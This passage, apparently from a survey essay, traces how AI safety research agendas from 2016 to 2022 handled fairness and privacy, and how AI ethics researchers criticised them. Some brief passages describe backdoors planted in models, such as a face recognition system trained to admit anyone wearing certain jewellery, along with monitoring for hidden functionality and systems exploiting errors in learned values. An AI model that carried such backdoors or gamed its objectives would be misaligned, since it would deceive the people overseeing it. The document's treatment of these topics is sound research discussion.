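| Abuse | Monitoring, as anomaly detection | Anomaly detection "is essential in detecting malicious uses of ML systems" |
| Transparency | Monitoring, as honest outputs and hidden functionality | Language models "do not provide faithful explanations", and researchers could build tools to "better foresee unexpected jumps in capabilities" |
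| Policy | Partly systemic safety, partly the list of supported areas | Policy and governance work "will be integral to safe deployment", but the agenda focuses on technical research |
| Fairness | List of supported areas | A name and one reference |
| Privacy | List of supported areas | A name and two references |

Security is the closest match in the 2021 agenda, which puts research on fooling trained models under robustness and most research on corrupting their training data under monitoring, as "backdoors". In its example of a backdoor, an attacker secretly teaches a face recognition system to open a building to anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. The agenda does not mention the more ordinary failure of a face recognition system that keeps locking out darker-skinned employees.

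The 2021 agenda matches the 2016 paper less closely on abuse. Amodei and colleagues asked how to prevent people from using systems to harm others, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mostly ask how an operator could notice such use. An anomaly detector helps only against people the operator wants to stop. If a government runs a face recognition system to identify protesters, searching for a protester is normal use and would not trigger an alarm. The 2021 agenda also cites the open letter on autonomous weapons, the only work the 2016 paper cited under abuse, but as evidence that future international crises may be dangerous.

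In 2016 the question about transparency was how to understand complicated systems in general. The 2021 agenda has narrower questions, such as whether a model's output matches what it internally represents as true, whether it contains a backdoor, and whether it has an ability that nobody has tested for. Good answers to these would not explain why a model rejected someone's loan application, which is often what people want from transparency.

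The 2021 agenda covers only part of policy. Under systemic safety, Hendrycks and colleagues propose machine learning tools to help leaders forecast events and notice neglected questions, and they suggest that auditing tools for regulators could become part of the area. They leave lawmaking to others because they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers. That is a sensible reason to leave out lawmaking, but it does not apply to fairness or privacy, since the works they cite on those subjects in their list of related areas are all technical.

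The 2021 agenda discusses economic effects, which the 2016 list placed under policy, as background to alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that maximising wealth with advanced machine learning may "sharply exacerbate inequality", and add that inequality predicts aggression and conflict. They treat inequality as a possible cause of violence and do not discuss whether it is unjust.

### Privacy and fairness inside the four areas

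Privacy comes up once in the discussion of alignment, as an example of corporate misconduct. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that companies may give AI systems goals that do not serve the public, and mention firms that destroyed rain forests, lied about cigarettes, cut corners on safety or chose to "invade user privacy". For the last example, they cite Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. They propose no research in response, because they then turn to technical problems that would remain even if society chose ideal goals.

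"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" mentions deliberate invasions of privacy in its discussion of alignment, but engineers can do little about these on their own. It does not cover accidental leaks from trained models, which engineers can measure and reduce, and which Carlini had studied for years.

Several of the agenda's proposals closely resemble privacy research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest implanting hidden functions in a model to check whether a detection method finds them. Carlini had done much the same in 2019, when he planted invented secrets in training text to test whether a model memorised them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want methods that make a model forget a dangerous ability, and warn that the ability may only be hidden or partly removed. A company that tries to remove somebody's phone number from a trained model has the same problem.

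The agenda's citations on robustness include a paper that uses differential privacy, a technique from privacy research, to certify that a model will withstand attacks. The mathematics that limits the influence of one person's record can also limit how much a small change to an image affects its label.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" recommends research on calibration, but good overall calibration does not ensure fairness, because a model can still misjudge every group. Suppose a lending model gives 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, a 70 per cent chance of repaying. If 90 people in one group repay and 50 in the other, 140 of the 200 repay, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. Yet it underrates the first group by 20 percentage points and overrates the second by as much. Researchers who follow the agenda could check calibration separately for each group, but the agenda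 does not recommend this.

The agenda's sentence on policy and governance also cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Gebru had also co-written the audit of face programs. Much of the critique concerns what goes into training data, which model builders decide. The agenda doesn't discuss any of the paper's arguments, and it cites the paper under policy rather than in the four areas where a model builder might have used it.

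### Fairness as a value for a model to learn

Fairness features most in the discussion of "value learning", which means training models to represent human values that are hard to define and measure. This is meant to let companies and policymakers give AI systems better goals than clicks or viewing time. Hendrycks and colleagues write that important values "include wellbeing, fairness, and people getting what they deserve". They say a good deal about how to model wellbeing, but on fairness they say only that models used in legal settings must understand justice and should therefore learn the law.

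Value learning uses a different idea of fairness from the literature the agenda cites. Hardt and colleagues treated fairness as a property of a system's decisions, which an auditor can measure even if the system has no concept of fairness. In value learning, a model learns from human judgements to predict what people would call fair. Its designers can then use those predictions in another system's objective.

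A model could predict people's moral judgments very well and still fail to prevent discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 10 per cent of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 30 per cent in another, mostly because the second group has shorter credit histories. If people are asked about a single refusal, many will find a short credit history an acceptable reason, and a model trained on their answers will approve each refusal. The gap between 10 and 30 per cent appears only in the totals for each group. The model could judge those totals if someone gave them to it, but that person would already have done the auditor's work of compiling them.

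A model may recognise unfairness and still not act on that knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point about values in general. They write that sociopaths can be intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to act morally. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues treat learning values and acting on them as separate research problems. They also warn that a system trying to maximise a learned value has an incentive to exploit any errors in it. A statistical criterion can be gamed too, but an outsider can check it against the lender's records without trusting a second model.

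There is also the question of how much fairness should count against other goals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that agents balance many values so that none dominates by accident. In the simplest version, the agent maximises a weighted sum,

U = w₁ · wellbeing + w₂ · fairness + …,

and a large enough gain in wellbeing can then make up for any amount of unfairness. Thomas and colleagues had instead set a limit on unfair behaviour that the system must respect whatever else it achieves. The agenda does recommend teaching systems to obey constraints, so it has room for such a limit, but it does not connect constraints with fairness.

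One advantage of value learning is that it can use information the statistical criteria ignore. A model trained on human judgements and given a description of how each score works might distinguish a score based on race from one based on wealth, even when their statistics are identical, as in the example by Hardt and colleagues. The agenda also proposes training models to recognise when a case is morally contentious and to learn the values of different stakeholders. Those abilities could help people choose between incompatible fairness criteria, which they cannot do by measurement alone.

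The advantage of learned values depends on whose judgements the model learns. If most of the people who supply them belong to groups that rarely suffer discrimination, the model may learn to overlook it. Learned values would therefore be better used alongside measurements of outcomes for different groups than in place of them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say that they meant learned values to replace these measurements, but their agenda does not include any.

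### Existential risk in 2022

A year later, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave researchers a method for judging how their work affects existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They wrote that much AI safety research is motivated by reducing this risk, and cited the 2021 agenda in support. The agenda was less explicit about this motivation, although its importance scores also suggested it.

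The guide does not classify fairness research. Neither fairness nor privacy is among its twelve research problems, eight speculative hazards or five worked examples, and it omits the statement of support made in 2016 and 2021. Hendrycks and Mazeika keep the 2021 agenda's four areas, but add that a large share of safety research would also fit under AI security, transparency and machine ethics. The 2016 agenda listed security and transparency only as "related problems".

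A few passages come close to discussing fairness and privacy. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention equality as a value that economic incentives neglect, which makes problems related to it more likely to be neglected too. They discuss surveillance under "value lock-in", the danger that a powerful group could impose its values permanently. On this view, the main problem with surveillance is that it could keep a regime in power indefinitely, and its effect on the people being watched is secondary. A leak of sensitive data appears only as a general example of how to analyse risk, alongside a chemical leak and a car crash.

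Value learning is also no longer a separate problem. Its closest successor is "moral decision-making", for which Hendrycks and Mazeika list goods that a model should understand, including pleasure, autonomy, knowledge, friendship and love. The list is open-ended, but it does not include fairness, which the 2021 agenda had named.

A questionnaire in an appendix to the guide asks researchers to describe a future scenario in which their work could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life" or bring some other large benefit. Equalising a lender's error rates would not prevent such a loss, so fairness researchers would have to describe another benefit. They would probably have more to say about indirect effects, because the guide's list of factors that contribute to safety includes audits, standards, social pressure and regulation.

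Hendrycks and Mazeika consider it especially important that safety research avoid making AI systems more capable in general. Fairness research would also do well by this standard, since equalising error rates often makes a system slightly less accurate. But the lower accuracy would count against it on whether companies would adopt it, because those under competitive pressure may not use a method that reduces economic value unless regulators require it.

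Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "simplistic" to require that all safety work reduce risks directly. A researcher who agrees could defend fairness work much as Critch had, as practice in setting and enforcing rules for AI, but Hendrycks and Mazeika do not make that argument.

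## How did AI ethics researchers respond to being left out?

In October 2016, four months after Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Crawford and Calo (2016) complained in *Nature* that thinking about AI had a "blind spot". Kate Crawford studies the social effects of technology and Ryan Calo is a law professor, and both had helped to organise the White House workshops that summer. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. They did not mention "Concrete Problems", but later critics went through it problem by problem.

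### The "blind spot" in AI research

Crawford and Calo described three common responses to worries about AI's social effects. Companies followed the law and industry practice, and patched their products after a scandal, as Google did with its photo labels. Designers asked likely users about their values, but usually assumed somebody would build the system whatever the answers were. Public debate was full of thought experiments about machines that rule people and driverless cars that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo thought all three responses had some value but were not enough. They proposed "social-systems analysis", which would examine a system's effects on everyone concerned, from its conception to its regulation.

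One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a system in Chicago that identified people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the police became more likely to target those people, but crime did not fall. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to ask local people about the policing behind the data, whereas an engineer might respond by improving the predictions. They also wanted researchers to ask whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

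Another example is closer to the 2016 agenda. A model for predicting complications from pneumonia advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care. Amodei and colleagues would surely have called this an accident, and their agenda is broad enough to include misleading training data. Crawford and Calo would also have examined the hospital's rules and the insurance policies that shaped its records.

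The two groups had more in common than the later quarrel suggests. When Olah announced the 2016 paper, he complained that most discussion of AI safety was speculative, and Crawford and Calo had much the same complaint about public debate. But Amodei and colleagues offered experiments that a small team could start at once, while Crawford and Calo mostly offered questions. Their instruction to think through all possible effects on all parties is hard to follow. They acknowledged this and argued that the methods did not exist yet and that governments, foundations and companies should pay to develop them.

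### A car crash, a film contest and a cancer adviser

The most direct reply to the 2016 paper came from Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They posted this short workshop paper online in January 2024, but Dobbe dated it to 2020 in later work, so they wrote it before the 2021 agenda and well before ChatGPT. In 2020, both were at the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre for research on AI's social effects.

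Raji and Dobbe took three of the five problems from the 2016 paper, found real cases that fitted the descriptions, and asked what the descriptions left out.

Raji and Dobbe illustrated safe exploration, which concerns harm done while a system is learning, with companies that collect driving data on public roads. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S had a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, after its Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe considered these errors only part of the explanation. They argued that the companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public and should have expected failures, so the safeguards around the software mattered more.

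They relied on reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates such crashes. As they summarise its findings, the Uber operator was distracted by a phone throughout the trip. Managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the agency blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have taken control at any moment but relied too much on the system. The car judged the driver's attention by the handling of the steering wheel, and this method did not work well. Safety researchers had studied whether a machine will let a person interrupt it, but in this case the car would have allowed it and the driver wasn't ready to intervene.

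The crashes match the 2016 problem only loosely. Exploration usually means trying something to see what happens, and neither car was doing that with a manoeuvre, as far as the paper describes the crashes. Raji and Dobbe also compared the Uber crash with the "absent supervisor" in DeepMind's gridworlds. That game is about an agent that misbehaves when nobody is watching, but the software in Tempe would have failed whoever was watching.

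Raji and Dobbe used a privacy case to illustrate side effects. Netflix ran a contest to improve its film recommendations and gave contestants anonymized records of what its subscribers had watched. In 2006 two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, published a method for breaking the data's anonymity. Subscribers later sued, and Netflix then cancelled a further contest. American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have given up the gain in accuracy without that law.

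The privacy breach came from publishing data to build a better system, whereas a robot that breaks a vase does harm while it is running. The company also stood to benefit from the practice that exposed its subscribers. Raji and Dobbe extended the point to other harms involved in building AI systems, such as the poor pay of workers who label disturbing images and the collection of millions of faces to train and test face recognition. Even if an engineer trained a face recognition program with differential privacy, the developer would still have had to collect the faces.

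It is less clear whether Netflix knowingly accepted the harm. If it believed at first that the records were anonymous, the original exposure was unexpected and could count as an accident under the 2016 definition. Netflix could not make that argument after 2006, so the critics' strongest evidence from this case is what the company was prepared to do once it had been warned.

Raji and Dobbe illustrated scalable oversight, the problem of a goal that takes too many resources to check often, with a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. According to Raji and Dobbe, health privacy laws made patient records unavailable, so the system learned from official guidelines and published studies instead. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the system adapted badly to new evidence. American regulators approved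 a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

Raji and Dobbe present the project's closure as a consequence of failings like the drug incident, which they date to 2018, but the article they cite for the closure is from 2017. They also report that no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients. If so, human oversight worked in this case, though at considerable expense. The case is also unusual in that protecting patients' privacy made the system worse.

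### Harm that the designer accepts

Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should study mistakes in how people build, integrate and maintain systems, as well as flaws in theoretical design. They also concluded that researchers should test their lists of safety problems against real failures, and judge accidents by the effects on everyone concerned as well as by whether a system did what its designers intended. Judging accidents this way, they argued, requires giving affected communities a meaningful way to dissent.

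None of these responses is a request to add fairness to the list. Raji and Dobbe acknowledged that the existing vocabulary captured a range of real problems, but they objected to defining accidents by comparing the result with what the designer had in mind. A company that sells a product it knows harms somebody gets the result it expected, and so does the lender who keeps surnames in a loan model despite knowing that they reveal caste. If Amodei and colleagues had made fairness a sixth problem but kept their definition, it would still have excluded the lender's decision.

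A defender of the 2016 paper could reasonably reply that a limited scope is not a dismissal. Amodei and colleagues had said that they were discussing one class of problem and had listed abuse and policy separately, so they never claimed to cover harm that a company accepts. This largely answers the Netflix case but not the Uber case, which was plainly an accident in their own sense because Uber wanted a car that avoided pedestrians and did not get one. Their agenda sorts accidents by which part of the technical design went wrong, so it has no category for managers who don't look at the recordings.

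Raji and Dobbe chose their three examples to fit the problems and did not sample from all failures of AI systems, so they could show that organisational causes exist but not how common they are. Their claim that investigators "hardly ever" attribute such failures to a technological malfunction is far too strong for the handful of incidents they describe. Accident investigators also look for causes that somebody can correct, so a finding about safety culture does not mean that the software was unimportant. If the car had recognised the woman in Tempe, she might well have survived.

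Raji and Dobbe also did not address two of the five problems, reward hacking and distributional shift. Distributional shift would have been a harder test of their argument, because a technical diagnosis explains much of what Buolamwini and Gebru found in their audit of face programs. Raji and Dobbe called their paper an initial investigation, and it is best read that way. It refutes the idea that technical categories are enough to explain accidents, though Amodei and colleagues probably did not hold that idea.

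### Choices that no amount of data can settle

Dobbe had meanwhile been working on the underlying question of who decides what a system should do. A first version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) came out before the workshop paper. The later version (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguished two situations that engineers tend to treat alike. In "normative uncertainty", there is a right way for the system to behave, but the system has yet to learn it. In "normative indeterminacy", people have not agreed on a standard, so the system has no settled standard to learn.

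They took the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when they matter about equally, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would settle the question. The choice between equal error rates and equally reliable labels, which Chouldechova showed are generally incompatible, looks like a hard choice because making one criterion slightly easier to meet would not persuade many supporters of the other.

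Dobbe and colleagues then criticised three groups, each for relying on one kind of feedback:

| Approach | Feedback it relies on | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour | Behaviour may be hard to observe, or observing it may require surveillance |
| Value pluralism, the view that values have no common scale | Refusing unsuitable systems, such as face recognition | Refusal alone may not lead to a more just alternative |
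| Fairness research | Measuring and reducing unequal outcomes | Someone still has to decide which definition of fairness to use |

Fairness research and the alignment research that had supposedly excluded it both appear here as incomplete approaches to safety. Alignment researchers also have their own reason to care about privacy, given in the table's first row. A system that learns what people value by observing them has to monitor their behavior.

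Dobbe and colleagues proposed that developers state whom a system is meant to serve and how others may hold it to account. Developers should then, they argued, give affected people ways to object throughout the system's development and use. Dissent is valuable because it can show that the original specification was wrong, an error that may never be found if the system only learns preferences within that specification.

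Gilbert made a related complaint in a paper with Andrus and others that compared fairness research, AI safety and robotics. They thought each field justified its authority by presenting a social problem as one its own techniques could handle. That criticism applies to fairness metrics as much as to reward functions.

Many engineers would object that advice like this is difficult to use. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "scoping argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Words such as "justice" and "inclusivity" may be important without specifying what to change in a model. The objection is partly right about Dobbe and colleagues' framework, which covers when developers should consult people but not what to do if those people keep disagreeing, even though someone must still choose a threshold before the system is released.

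The two kinds of work could still be combined. The algorithm by Thomas and colleagues requires its user to first specify which behaviour is unacceptable, and deliberation among affected people is one way to decide that. If deliberation produces no answer, an engineer at least knows that the choice was political rather than mathematical.

### Reliable models in unsafe systems

By 2025, at least one major safety document included fairness and privacy. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, listed bias among the malfunctions of general-purpose AI and privacy among its systemic risks. Dobbe was still dissatisfied. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply published days before an international summit in Paris, Dobbe (2025) argued that the report's experts had confused safety with reliability.

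He drew on system safety, a branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson that treats accidents as products of interactions among machines, people and organisations. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Reliability is not sufficient for safety, because an accurate face recognition program can help someone persecute a minority. It is also not necessary. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aeroplanes still fly safely because pilots receive new measurements and are trained for sudden changes.

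The *International AI Safety Report* had described how malfunctions, including bias, can cause unintended harm even when users mean no harm. Dobbe also asked whose intentions mattered. An ordinary user may have no way to notice that a system is biased, but once researchers have documented the bias, the system's developer can foresee the harm. He thought calling the harm "unintended" shifted responsibility from the company to the customer. The same point applies to the 2016 definition, under which an accident has to be unexpected.

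Dobbe's strongest claim was that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, since nobody can judge software safe without knowing where people will use it. He accepted that technical methods may make a model more reliable, but denied that they could establish its safety. His claim goes too far if it means that work on models contributes little. When a language model memorises a stranger's phone number, every product built on that model may repeat it, and the developer can remove the risk for all of them by fixing the model.

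He also kept fairness and privacy separate from safety. Near the end of his reply, he named both, along with justice, access and security, as further public values that the methods of system safety can promote. Amodei and colleagues had likewise listed fairness and privacy beside safety, but their 2016 paper only referred readers to other people's work on them. He thought they needed the same kind of analysis as safety.

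Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) connected this argument to earlier safety debates and disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, and the title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, which argued against blaming crashes only on careless drivers. Kroll and colleagues argued that people inside the organisations behind many famous disasters had known of the hazards, as some engineers knew of the faulty seals on the space shuttle Challenger. Organisational and economic pressures kept others from acting, so the disasters were not freak events.

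Kroll and colleagues use Boeing's 737 MAX to show why testing a component is not enough. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and two fatal crashes followed. Amodei and colleagues might have recognised this as a kind of distributional shift, since evidence from one setting failed to carry over to another. Kroll and colleagues focused more on the business pressure that made Boeing suppress safety work.

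They made the same use of the health algorithm that underrated black patients' needs. They wrote that its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but had not seen that medical costs were a biased proxy. The 2016 agenda would lead an engineer to replace the proxy. Kroll and colleagues would also ask how the organisation came to choose it and why nobody in a position to object noticed. These remedies are compatible, and a company that only replaced the proxy could easily choose another bad one next time.

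Kroll and colleagues grouped tests of fairness and bias with tests of alignment, as checks on model properties that are necessary but do not make a deployed system safe. They rejected altogether "questions of risk 'from AI'" and hypothetical future inventions, citing Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, among others, on the movements behind such concerns. This rejection does not follow from their account of disasters. Challenger's engineers were warning about an explosion that had not happened yet, and system safety exists partly to anticipate unprecedented losses. Their account does support asking anyone who predicts a catastrophe to say which people, institutions and incentives would produce it.

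### The pause letter

The argument became a public quarrel in March 2023. On March 28, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by more than 2,000 people, calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Gebru and her co-authors on the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" replied in a statement published by her research institute (DAIR, 2023). They accepted some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but called it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

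The statement said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power. The researchers wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. They also wanted people such as migrants, artists and the workers who filter disturbing output to have a say. Like Raji and Dobbe, they were concerned with who makes the decisions, and they did not ask for new fairness metrics or privacy techniques.

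The pause letter had cited their paper, which seems to have made matters worse. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, told Reuters that the letter set out priorities that suited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

A six-month pause might have advanced some of the researchers' goals. If training ever larger models requires taking more data and hiring more underpaid workers, it would have interrupted both. The researchers did not consider this in their statement, although they agreed that the race to build larger systems was a choice.

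People worried about catastrophe had a more basic reply based on scale. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, answered a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. As its title suggests, the idea is that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that would kill eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which is more than enough to justify some research, even for someone who thinks the event very unlikely.

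The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure the probability the way ProPublica measured the errors of COMPAS. If the probability is a thousand times smaller than assumed, so is the expected loss. The calculation also leaves out who bears the harm and whether anyone is responsible for it, both major concerns in "Stochastic Parrots". AI ethics researchers could add that concentrated power is itself a very large harm, so scale does not obviously count against their priorities.

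Another reply is that an additional researcher may achieve more on a problem that few others study. The 2021 agenda scored its problems partly on this basis, and Critch thought that fairness had become much less neglected between 2015 and 2020. This is a good reason for some researchers to choose other subjects. It is less relevant to the 2023 statement, which was a complaint about the conduct of companies, because companies can neglect a problem even if researchers have written thousands of papers about it.

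The 2016 paper set no minimum amount of harm for the problems it covered, and it included safe exploration, which was already well studied. On the paper's own terms, then, neither the scale of the harm nor a lack of existing research can explain why it left fairness and privacy off its list of problems.

### Was there a schism?

Journalists began to describe the dispute as a split between "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Emily Bender, another Stochastic Parrots author, rejected that description in a July 2023 blog post, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (Bender, 2023). She pointed out that a schism divides something that was once whole. In the opening, which the website OODA Loop reprinted, she contrasted people frightened by fantasies of all-powerful AI with people studying harms that were already happening. She did not accept that they were two sides of one debate.

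The early history mostly supports her account of the origins. The FAT/ML workshops grew out of worries about discrimination by "big data", and much of the safety debate grew out of Bostrom's work on superintelligence, so the two were never a single movement. But if she means that they had nothing to do with each other, she understates the contact between them. Varshney put discrimination and physical danger under one definition of safety in 2016, and Thomas and colleagues handled both with one algorithm. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, writing about the pause letter, call them "two overlapping communities", which seems about right.

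Outsiders could mistake AI ethics and AI safety for one field because the terms have similar meanings. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought the terms were more or less synonymous, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

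### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Crawford and Calo's 2016 charge became the standard objection to work on extinction. In the version Roytburg and Miller describe, money, talent and attention are limited, and devoting them to speculative disasters takes them away from people whom AI systems already harm, many of them from marginalised groups. It also delays justice for those people until someone has dealt with the hypothetical danger. This is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it.

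Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part about public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 3,000 in each of the first two and 4,800 in the third. All were in the United States except 1,500 British participants in the second. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be consistent across groups.

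Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. These were the differences:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p-value |
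|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted their p-values because testing many hypotheses makes chance findings more likely.

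Six of the seven differences are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed significance. It deserves to be taken seriously, but it did not recur in the larger third study, where participants rated all the outcomes rather than only one statement of each kind. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

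The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias, but they provide little evidence about the effect of months of such coverage. Participants could also rate themselves as very worried about everything, while a funder with a fixed budget or a minister drafting one bill has to choose. Crawford and Calo had written about researchers being distracted, and the 2023 statement was about regulation. A survey of the general public can't show whether a grant-maker moved money from fairness to extinction, or whether a government held a summit on extinction when it would otherwise have legislated on fairness.

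Some on the safety side claimed more than this. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited the experiments and called the distraction claim simply untrue. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which leaves open that it sometimes does.

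Even people who care mainly about extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages described nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long. They work for campaigning or advisory organisations, so they were looking for messages that persuade, and a persuasive message need not reflect the right priorities. A campaign could also follow their advice closely without mentioning the harms that fairness and privacy researchers had started with, such as biased risk scores and leaked medical records.

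## How did fairness and privacy become part of safety and alignment work, and who objected?

Companies that build language models were already treating discrimination as an alignment problem while critics and defenders argued about what the safety agendas had left out. They introduced this approach in two papers within about six months of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and four of the six people who wrote the 2016 agenda helped write them. Amodei and Olah co-wrote the first at Anthropic, and Christiano and Schulman co-wrote the second at OpenAI.

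### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed a memorable standard: an AI is "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The first requirement under "harmless" is that the assistant should "not be offensive or discriminatory, either directly or through subtext or bias". The assistant should also refuse to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb, and take care when its advice could have serious consequences.

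An assistant that discriminates fails this standard even if its developer knew about the discrimination and tolerated it. The fuller 2016 definition of an accident had excluded that case. But Askell and colleagues did not settle what counts as harm, writing that it varies across people and cultures and that whoever deploys an AI has to take responsibility for how alignment is defined.

They acknowledged that some people regarded alignment as speculative or as a diversion from more pressing problems with existing systems. Partly in reply, they argued that developers should take the social effects of current models seriously and treat testing those models as "an essential safety project". They thought that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless would make real progress on those effects.

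The technology had also changed. People can ask a language assistant for anything, unlike a cleaning robot with one job, so the assistant can fail in ways that no designer has listed. Askell and colleagues saw an advantage in a very broad definition because it encourages testers to pose many kinds of challenges.

The drawback is that "harmless" covers failures with little in common. If a model learns to refuse every request for bomb-making instructions but still writes worse references for women than for men, a single harmlessness score would go up. The paper's short notes on what the three words mean also leave out privacy, although an assistant that recites a stranger's phone number is surely not harmless.

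### DeepMind's list of risks

Privacy had a more secure place in a list DeepMind published the same month. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas. The first area is discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, and the second, "information hazards", is mostly about privacy. DeepMind had assigned both subjects to an ethics unit in 2017. The report's 23 authors drew on research in AI ethics and AI safety, and they wanted to broaden the discussion in both fields.

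The first area covers several distinct problems that are often grouped together as "bias". A model may repeat stereotypes, or it may treat one way of living as normal, for example by assuming that every family consists of a mother, a father and a child. It may also produce abusive language, or work less well for people who speak certain languages or belong to certain groups. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Weidinger and colleagues warned, for example, that filtering out toxic speech can lower a model's performance for some social groups.

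The report distinguishes between leaking private information and correctly inferring it. Differential privacy helps with leaks but does not stop a model from inferring somebody's religion from their writing, for example. Weidinger and colleagues also listed surveillance, under malicious uses, and chatbots that prompt users to disclose private information. The 2016 agenda's question about privacy had covered only learning from sensitive data.

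Their exclusions were nearly the opposite of those in the safety agendas. They left out risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities several years away, and referred readers to the literature on existential risk. They considered only the operation of language models, so they also left out the working conditions of the people who label training data, which Raji and Dobbe had counted among the harms of building AI systems.

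### InstructGPT's bias tests

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI put the new idea of alignment into practice. They wanted a model to follow its users' intentions, and they counted "not being biased, toxic, or otherwise harmful" among the intentions that users leave unstated.

Ouyang and colleagues applied a form of preference training to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, which GPT-3 then learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

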